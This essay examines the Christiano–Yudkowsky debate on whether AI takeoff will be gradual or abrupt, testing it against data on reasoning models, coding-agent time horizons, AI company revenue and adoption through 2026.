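Yudkowsky answered the request in September 2021, in a long commentary on the essay. He named the Wright brothers, nuclear fission, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and two programs from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo beat a top player at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins.

Yudkowsky used these examples to dispute Christiano's assumption that a slightly worse version of a machine, had it existed, would have had almost the same effect. He replied that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the effect. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, he said, yet played far better than earlier programs. He also argued that nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that none of the Wrights' earlier machines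 flew as the Flyer did but at a fifth of the speed. The Wright example is weaker than he suggested, because their 1902 glider had already made controlled flights of more than 600 feet.

Fission is his best example of a small change in design with an enormous effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If k is the average number of neutrons that replace each one in the next generation, then:

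neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

Yudkowsky compared AI systems just below and just above the point at which they can keep improving themselves to nuclear piles in which each neutron produces an average of 0.999 or 1.001 new ones. After 10,000 generations, a pile at 0.999 has about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a pile at 1.001 has about 22,000 for every one at the start. He granted that the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, had been almost critical an hour earlier, but he thought this was irrelevant because its output then was so different.

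Alexander found the comparison confusing because an AI has nothing like the loss of neutrons that makes a reaction die out. He thought any AI that could reliably improve itself should eventually improve a lot, so the useful question was how long each improvement would take. The history of the pile was also more gradual than the arithmetic suggests. It produced about half a watt when it first ran, and the first bomb exploded more than two and a half years later.

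Yudkowsky also described an AI that lacks one part. In his scenario, engineers have built something like a chimpanzee's mental equipment: senses it can deliberately use to imagine things, a store of concepts, and memory of past events and practised skills. They then add reflection, the ability to think about its own thinking, and get something like a human mind. Unlike a human brain, it can immediately run on a hundred times as much hardware. It then has more thinking power than its designers and can design a smarter successor.

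He offered this as one possibility among many, not as a forecast. It is a pure missing-piece claim, and it depends on the usual assumption that the other parts are already good. It also differs from the historical cases in that developers can often improve an AI program by giving it more hardware, whereas the Wrights could not have multiplied the Flyer's range by building it a hundred times larger. If more hardware also improved the finished system, a very large jump in performance could come soon after the first demonstration.

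Christiano's test measures economic value, however, and Yudkowsky expected regulation to delay AI's economic effects. He thought that AI might destroy the world before regulators let ordinary people buy a driverless car. In 2021, he said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it. He cited AlphaFold 2 as a large technical advance that had barely affected the world outside laboratories. Christiano suspected that its effect was small because it was not yet worth much.

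### Why so few people were building aeroplanes

Christiano pointed out, in response to the Wright example, that the Flyer had to improve greatly before it mattered, which he thought was closely related to why so few people were working on airplanes. Airlines first made money from passengers alone 33 years after the first flight. As aircraft became valuable, he said, aviation became an industry with more investment and steadier progress. He expected the same of AI. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected that to reach trillions before AI could take over its own development. With that much at stake, he argued, competitors would already have made the easy improvements, so nobody could leap far ahead.

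Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, described two possible explanations for the Wrights' success. One was that they knew an important secret that everyone else had missed. The other was that many people could see that something like an aeroplane was possible, but only enthusiasts cared enough to build one because there was little money in it. Neither explanation fits the record well. The Wrights' main insight was hardly a secret, since Wilbur had explained the need for control in a public lecture in 1901. Indifference was not the only obstacle either, since Samuel Langley had generous funding and his full-size machine still never flew.

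Yudkowsky answered that big advances could still come from areas that had received little investment. He said the most powerful AI might belong to an obscure branch of the field, where one company had spent a billion dollars before any other spent a hundred million, while the rest of the industry made its money elsewhere. He agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought core research teams rarely gain much from growing beyond about 50 people.

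Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far AI had already come. Christiano saw AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, as AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer, and thought AI was now in the long period between the first flight and commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thought AI still lacked some large insights and had not yet reached its first flight. The same history can therefore support either forecast, depending on whether AI's first demonstration has already happened.

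### Disagreements about Go and the human brain

Some of the dispute concerned facts that better data could settle. One was the size of AlphaGo's jump. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. He then redid the sum with Elo ratings, which measure players' strength by their results against one another. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's 2017 successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which gives:

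(3,200 − 5 × 200) ÷ 200 = 11 years ahead of the trend

He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and noted that ratings from games a program plays against versions of itself tend to exaggerate its strength. His final guess was still about ten years, which he conceded was "just a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts counts a jump of that size as substantial. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had chosen his original measure, the handicap stones that even out a game between unequal players, afterwards to make the progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

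Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually nearly agreed on the size of the jump in Go but not on its cause. Christiano thought Go had advanced quickly because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, and he predicted that such jumps would become rarer as investment grew. Yudkowsky took the jump as a sign that AI could break a trend.

They also disagreed about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Alexander said that the steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. He estimated that the second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history would be about one year, which is too short for a four-year doubling.

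In 2018 Christiano argued that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is misleading because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, while AI companies deliberately pursue useful abilities. Alexander compared evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to hire salespeople. Its sales leap when it finally hires some, but a company that cared about profit would have hired them from the start. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what is possible, because a small evolutionary change to an animal adapted to life as an ape produced one that could build a nuclear reactor.

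Christiano and Yudkowsky then argued about brain size. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky objected that elephants' brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, and that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long ago. He concluded that the ancestors of humans had acquired better mental algorithms, which made a larger brain worth having. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in other primates and in birds too, so whatever was special about humans had started earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster in the discussion, asked whether anyone had calculated how fast evolution should have enlarged brains if size were the main factor. Yudkowsky had no such calculation to hand, so both explanations remained possible.

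### Do base rates from other technologies apply to AI?

Cotra summed up Christiano's view as a general rule: new things first appear as small, poor prototypes and change the world only after a lot of investment. Bensinger agreed that the first AI with human-like general ability would be poor compared with later ones, but he saw no reason to expect it to be poor compared with the narrower AI systems before it. He argued that no physical law could make every prototype weak, because physical laws don't depend on what people consider important.

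Bensinger illustrated this with a thought experiment. Suppose an alien told someone in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day allow bombs that could destroy a city. What is the chance that the first such bomb would destroy the whole Earth? He thought the history of ships and buildings, which had grown steadily, was almost useless for answering this, and that even a little uncertain knowledge of physics would help far more.

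Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defended the use of history as a starting point. If one technology in twenty had made a comparable jump, he would start at 5 percent and revise the figure as he learned more about the bomb. "Entirely new physics" would be a good reason to raise it a lot. For AI he also started at about 5 percent, but he knew of no comparable detail that should make him raise it much. The standard rule for such revisions is:

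new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a jump is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear before a jump as otherwise would raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. Shah's method therefore allows a quick change of mind, but only if someone produces evidence of that strength.

Bensinger thought he already had evidence that general AI was an exception to the base rate for all technologies. Human intelligence had taken over the world once, and he defined human-like general AI by the same ability to do biochemistry or particle physics without having evolved for it. He said that worrying about the base rate was like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops do not sell books. Shah saw no reason to treat the human brain as a different kind of thing from a neural network that recognises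 images. He compared his position to guessing whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home. He would say probably not, but would change his mind if he learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

Their disagreement depends on whether AI with general abilities would be a new kind of machine or a larger version of existing ones, and counting past inventions cannot settle that. Bensinger assumes an answer in his bookshop comparison, which starts with someone who already knows what kind of shop they have entered. Shah's method is more cautious, but his 5 percent figure depended partly on which technologies he chose to count.

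Nuño Sempere commented that his survey of 50 technologies had given a much higher figure, 24 percent. Shah replied that this was the chance of a jump at any time in a technology's history, whereas the debate was about a jump at the point where AI reaches human ability. This is a strong point, because a technology with a century of development has many chances to jump. Shah also questioned some of the cases, arguing, for example, that a sudden rise in petroleum use does not show a sudden improvement in heating or travel.

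Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger underrated historical examples, and listed three ways in which they can inform a forecast:

- Different fields may resemble each other in some deep way, although Ngo found Bensinger's objections to this fairly persuasive.
- History is evidence about how people make discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, a route to general AI that needs none is more likely than one that does.
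- History is evidence about forecasters' mistakes. If people usually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies, they may be doing the same with AI.

Bensinger answered that the rarity of great insights might help predict how someone would build a bomb, but not how powerful it would be. That reply works for the size of a jump, but less well for its date or for Yudkowsky's idea of a neglected approach overtaking a whole industry, which depends on how often people find large insights that others have missed.

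Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised a practical problem with relying on the physics of each case. Start-ups constantly claim to be about to revolutionise an industry, often with plausible technical reasons. If he gave every such claim more than a 5 percent chance, he would expect many more revolutions than happen. He noted that the investor Peter Thiel, who had done extremely well financially, had backed many ambitious companies making physical products. Karnofsky thought none of them had come close to its original vision.

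Yudkowsky accused gradualists of applying their rule selectively. He said Steve Jobs could have offered almost any sum for a successor with 90 percent of his design sense and still failed to find one, even though the world has billions of people and will have far fewer AI projects. Christiano replied that he based his forecasts about technologies on how earlier technologies had developed, and that steady progress in batteries or solar panels gave him no reason to expect people to have similar talents. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for someone other than Tim Cook, and Yudkowsky said he was relying on a conversation.

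### Forecasts they could not turn into bets

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to state predictions in advance instead of citing AlphaGo after the event. His own example was Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, which he considered not yet useful in 2021. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants, and so on", which would greatly speed up programming well before AI became powerful enough to end the world. He guessed that Codex's value would soon reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

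Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and most programmers adopted it. He and Christiano considered betting on whether its income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but saw problems with the terms because programmers might adopt even a sudden improvement slowly, and competition might keep a company's income far below the value of its product. They also disagreed about world output. Christiano thought 10 percent growth in a year was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky doubted it, but a bet on this would not work well because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

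Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to identifying their disagreement when Cotra asked how long an AI would need to improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Both agreed that an AI able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thought the two systems would be years apart, because the time needed would shrink steadily, perhaps by half each year. Yudkowsky thought the gap could be much shorter. Christiano's scenario also ended in abrupt growth. He imagined AI's output doubling once a year until AI took over the research, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the six-month doubling and all later ones would fit within a single year.

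Alexander called the exchange of analogies "reference class tennis", in which each side answers a comparison with another that suits it better. Yudkowsky preferred comparisons to Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and DeepMind's programs, while Christiano preferred computers, ships, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution. Alexander noted that both men expected steady progress for now, so their forecasts matched until the final disaster. He thought Christiano had the better case, because a long period of gradual progress is a reason to expect more of it unless there is specific evidence of a sudden change. But he was uncertain enough to think people should prepare for both a gradual and a sudden takeoff.

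Readers' comments on OpenAI's GPT series of text generators gave one reason to take Yudkowsky's side seriously. Matthew Barnett showed that the models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting the next word of a standard set of texts. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had known in advance which score on that trend would make a model useful. Performance can therefore improve smoothly on the measure researchers track and still jump on the one users care about. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure his opponents named.

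The debate changed some readers' minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling fell by about 4 percent, to 69 percent. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Both figures measure the opinions of people who had probably followed the debate closely.

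Three months after the conversation, the two men bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, under an agreed definition of winning. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. Alexander had not worked out what the result would imply about the speed of a takeoff, but he advised readers to move slightly towards Yudkowsky's view if an AI won.

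## Reasoning models and coding agents, 2022 to 2026, judged by the same three dates

Christiano and Yudkowsky had their argument before most people had used a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers have since added two things that could be seen as missing components. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024 as o1-preview, work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents write software, run it and correct it with little supervision. Neither addition put AI ten years ahead of its trend, which is what AI Impacts counts as a substantial jump. But progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, and AI companies' sales have grown much faster than smartphone sales did.

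### What existed before o1-preview

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including what it has already written. If it writes out the steps to a hard question, it can build on each one instead of doing all the work while predicting a few words of an answer. In January 2022 researchers at Google showed that adding a few worked examples to a question was enough to make a model write such steps. With these examples, their largest model solved 57 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems, up from 18 percent.

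Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards whatever earns a reward, predates reasoning models, and DeepMind had used it for Go. In 2022 another group trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping mainly the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI combined these ideas on a larger scale, training its models to produce long chains of reasoning before they replied, but published few details. It reported that the full version of o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for its previous model.

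The first demonstration therefore dates from 2022 or 2024, depending on whether step-by-step answers count when a person has to ask for them. For two years before o1-preview, users had been asking models to "think step by step". This manually supplied part of the missing component, so the gain from o1-preview was smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### How far ahead of its trend was o1-preview?

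The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview scored 135.8. The jump in years depends on how fast the index had been rising:

| Source of the earlier rate | Points a year | Score predicted for September 2024 | Years ahead |
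|---|---|---|---|
| Record models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's line through models without reasoning | 6.4 | 132.6 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the pace before April 2024 | 8.3 | 131.9 | 0.5 |

The lowest rate is measured from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points in February 2024. Starting the trend at GPT-4 leaves out the leap that GPT-4 made and includes the flat year that followed. A trend based on that year alone would put o1-preview about 17 years ahead.

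The higher rates have problems too. Epoch AI fitted its line for models without reasoning to data up to February 2025, so nobody could have used it as a forecast in September 2024. The figure of 8.3 points a year depends on models from 2021 and 2022, for which Epoch AI had few test results. The 90 percent interval for o1-preview's score runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and the bottom is slightly below the line for models without reasoning.

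On any of the three baselines, the jump amounts to less than two years of progress. To be ten years ahead of even the slowest baseline, o1-preview would have needed about 161 points, which no model reached until April 2026. The point scale is a convention. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

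### Faster progress after 2024

The faster growth after the first jump had a larger effect than the jump itself. Record scores have risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with about 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, reached 162.5 in June 2026, about three years ahead of the earlier trend, which predicts 143.7 for that month. AI Impacts found that growth in other technologies also often sped up after a jump.

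It is less clear that reasoning caused the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But within the same few months, developers also gave models more computing power while answering, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning.

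The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts at a machine-learning problem without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of earlier data.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which would rule out reasoning models as its cause. That date is probably too early for two reasons. The analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so a sudden jump in September could appear only as an earlier bend. It also listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, whereas Epoch AI's later table gives the May version 127.2 points and a September version 132.7.

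Another way to test a missing-piece claim is to remove the part. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* did this with OpenAI's September 2026 model by making it answer without written reasoning. The model still had about an even chance of solving problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the test problems, but the researchers had earlier predicted a figure of only about 7 minutes by 2028. Unlike aeroplanes without controls, models without visible reasoning have continued to improve.

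### From Codex to agents that work for hours

OpenAI's Codex, released in 2021, turned a short description into a few lines of code. A coding agent runs a language model in a loop, where the model reads files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. The first agent has no single date because developers added tools, longer memory and better models over several years.

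METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Small gains in reliability can lengthen it greatly. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake at a constant rate per step, then:

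steps it can complete half the time ≈ 0.69 ÷ chance of a mistake per step

An agent that makes a fatal mistake once in 100 steps completes 69 steps half the time, and halving its error rate doubles the number of steps to 138. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

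The table gives METR's estimates on its original set of tasks, as Epoch AI reproduces them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 9–34 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 12–41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 | 14–59 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 46–163 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 67–271 |
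| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 109–1,225 |

Time horizons did not jump with o1-preview. Its horizon was 19 percent longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nearly three months earlier. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that gain takes less than two months. Six weeks after o1-preview, a model without reasoning did better. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR had to modify its software slightly to run o1-preview, which makes the comparison a little less exact. Reasoning seems to have become valuable for long programming tasks only as developers improved it and combined it with tools.

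The choice of tasks affects the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, although the models had not changed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes, according to the blogger Dubach. That was about two and a half months ahead of the 131-day trend from Opus 4.5. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it may not be able to detect a jump in newer models.

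An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace a programmer for 12 hours. At 80 percent reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes. METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, where instructions are vague and the existing code is untidy.

So far, the record supports Christiano's 2021 forecast that coding assistants would start out poor and gradually improve. The horizon grew at a steady percentage rate across several product generations, and no single release made agents useful. But a horizon that doubles every four or five months grows five- to eightfold in a year, which is faster than "gradual" suggests. The record is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expected steady progress before the final leap.

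### Are coding agents speeding up AI research?

Anthropic uses its own agents to develop new models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they help. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the unit used for the historical cases, twelve months at that pace put the company about a year ahead of its trend.

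METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

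Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, and no other change of pace. Outside observers may therefore see a sudden jump at release where the company saw gradual change.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the overall pace of work has only about doubled. Some of that gap may not be real, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

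### Revenue since 2024

AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which projects a year's sales from a recent shorter period.

| Company | Date | Yearly rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | an unnamed source |
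| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | the company |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | the company |

OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's first two figures, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and Axios reported the third. Anthropic's figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which covers the company's disclosures before it went public.

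Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. At the 2024 rate, a 4.7-fold rise would have taken 16 months, so by the end of 2025 revenue was about four months ahead of trend. Todd attributed the acceleration to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger share of the total. From July to October 2026, Anthropic grew at a rate of only about 2.4-fold a year, if the unnamed source's figure for July is right.

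Large economic value came quickly by historical standards. Within five years of Codex, customers were paying AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas passenger flying took 33 years to become profitable. Christiano's guess for Codex, under $10 million a year and then doubling annually, gives at most about $160 million after four doublings. The companies' totals include much besides coding tools, but he almost certainly expected too little. These totals are revenue, not profit, and Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of future spending, roughly half due before the end of 2030.

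Adoption among firms has been slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That is about 6 percentage points a year, compared with about 10 points a year for smartphone ownership among American adults from 2011 to 2013. The Census survey counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that depends on it, so heavier use by existing customers could raise revenue without changing the share.

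### More code, but not many more programs

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

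The gain shrank at each later stage of the work. Developers started about 50 percent more projects and published about 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strongly this limits the gain. If coding and human work count equally, and human work stays the same:

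output = (0.5 × coding⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Increasing coding by 180 percent, from 1 to 2.8, raises output by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

Software companies could get more from agents by reorganising around them, as factory owners did with electric motors. For example, they could change how they review and test code, or have agents do more of that work. The paper dates from May 2026, so it can't show whether they have begun to reorganise. New apps also need time to find users, and many may be personal tools meant for only one person.

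## Where the comparison between machine parts and AI abilities breaks down

Software firms may adopt coding agents much as factories adopted electric motors. Comparing a single AI ability with a machine part, such as a rudder or a filament, is harder to defend, because the two differ in at least six ways. Some of these differences make an abrupt gain from adding a missing ability less likely, and others make it more likely.

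### Abilities that overlap

John Carty could ask AT&T's engineers for a telephone repeater because he knew what it had to do. An AI ability such as planning is much harder to specify. A model that gets better at planning usually also gets better at programming and mathematics, because training on one kind of problem changes the network that handles the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If abilities improve together, one is unlikely to be missing while all the others are ready. But the index averages many tests, so it could rise smoothly even if a few abilities jumped.

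The ability to learn on the job may still be separate from the others. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a system of o3's design cannot learn new skills from experience without further training, however much engineers improve it. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner also treats human-like adaptability as a possible trigger for a sudden change. Learning on the job is therefore a reasonable candidate for a missing part, though developers already approximate it by letting models save notes and search old files.

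Overlap between AI abilities makes an abrupt gain less likely, but machine parts do not always improve independently either. The Wrights, for example, used wing data to design their aeroplane's propellers.

### People can fill the gaps

A programmer can correct an AI's code, but no person could have done the work of a missing half-wing on the Wright Flyer. AI can therefore be valuable while it still lacks important abilities, which makes its economic value less likely to arrive suddenly.

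The people who fill the gaps also limit the gain. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original work that people still do

If people still do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. The limit is 10 times the original pace if they do a tenth of the work and 100 times if they do a hundredth. It disappears when they do nothing. Early help from AI can therefore make the gain steeper at the end, when AI takes over the last human tasks.

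Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built an economic model of this process in 2023. Scott Alexander reports on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Davidson estimated AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The model's results depend on how easily AI can replace other inputs. With Davidson's value for this and equal weights for AI and human work, unlimited AI work would raise output fourfold. Demirer and colleagues' figure for coding tools implies an increase of only 26 percent.

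Even when people no longer limit progress, other bottlenecks may remain. A training run can take months and a chip factory takes years to build, so AI systems doing research could finish all the available work and then have to wait.

### Minimum requirements

An aeroplane with half the power it needs cannot take off, but most AI tests measure degrees of success, such as the share of problems a model solves. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and changed world politics at once. They expect no level of AI ability to be as unmistakable or to have such an immediate effect. As evidence, they cite o3, which some commentators called AGI and others considered a marginal improvement.

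Reliability may have a real threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the distance between what a model can do and what it does dependably a major barrier to useful agents, in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. A simple rule shows why a small improvement can matter so much. Letting an AI work unchecked pays when:

error rate × cost of an error < cost of checking

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and checking an answer costs $10. Checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 1 percent. A model that improves from 98 to 99.5 percent accuracy gains only 1.5 points on a test, but the user can stop checking its answers.

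However, the error rate at which users can stop checking differs between uses. It is 10 percent if a mistake costs $100 and 0.01 percent if a mistake costs $100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to cross such thresholds at very different times, which would make the total gain gradual. The total would jump only if many uses had similar thresholds, as with car buyers and battery prices. Graded abilities therefore make a general jump less likely, though individual uses can still change abruptly.

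### Instant delivery, slow adoption

The forum post *ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment* compares OpenAI's chatbot to the Flyer because both were crude but let people imagine what would follow. However, the Flyer never carried a passenger, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A company that found a missing ability could add it to software people already use, so a jump in performance could spread within days.

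In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, and in a newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic value would still take decades to appear. They divide the process into four stages: developing a method, turning it into products, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Better models speed up the first stage, but workers still have to learn new habits, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes. Their argument resembles Paul David's about the dynamo, and the Census figures on American firms fit it.

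They also stress that "deployment is not diffusion", because people may not use a feature they have access to. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Their use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This example also counts against a forecast of slow diffusion, because a single product change was enough to greatly increase use.

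The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, although the boldest set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve software, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys probably differed in whom they asked and what they counted, and neither measures how much doctors relied on the answers.

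Narayanan debated the speed of learning with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. She asked whether skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer instead. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about self-driving cars, which took decades to develop although teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It says the cars need too much data and that future AI may need less. Teenagers also have about sixteen years of experience of the physical world, but their use of it in learning to drive is an example of the transfer Cotra had in mind.

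Because AI is distributed as software, its use is more likely to change suddenly than the use of aeroplanes or steam engines was. The delay before it produces economic value should be longest in hospitals and courts, and shortest where the users build the AI themselves.

### Money and overlooked parts

The Wrights paid for their work on flight themselves, as a hobby, and had few serious rivals. AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so many more people are looking for any missing part, and several may find it at about the same time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings based on people's votes between rival models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's about 53 percent of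 the time. The ratings cover only models the public can try, but none of the four companies seems to have found a part the others lack.

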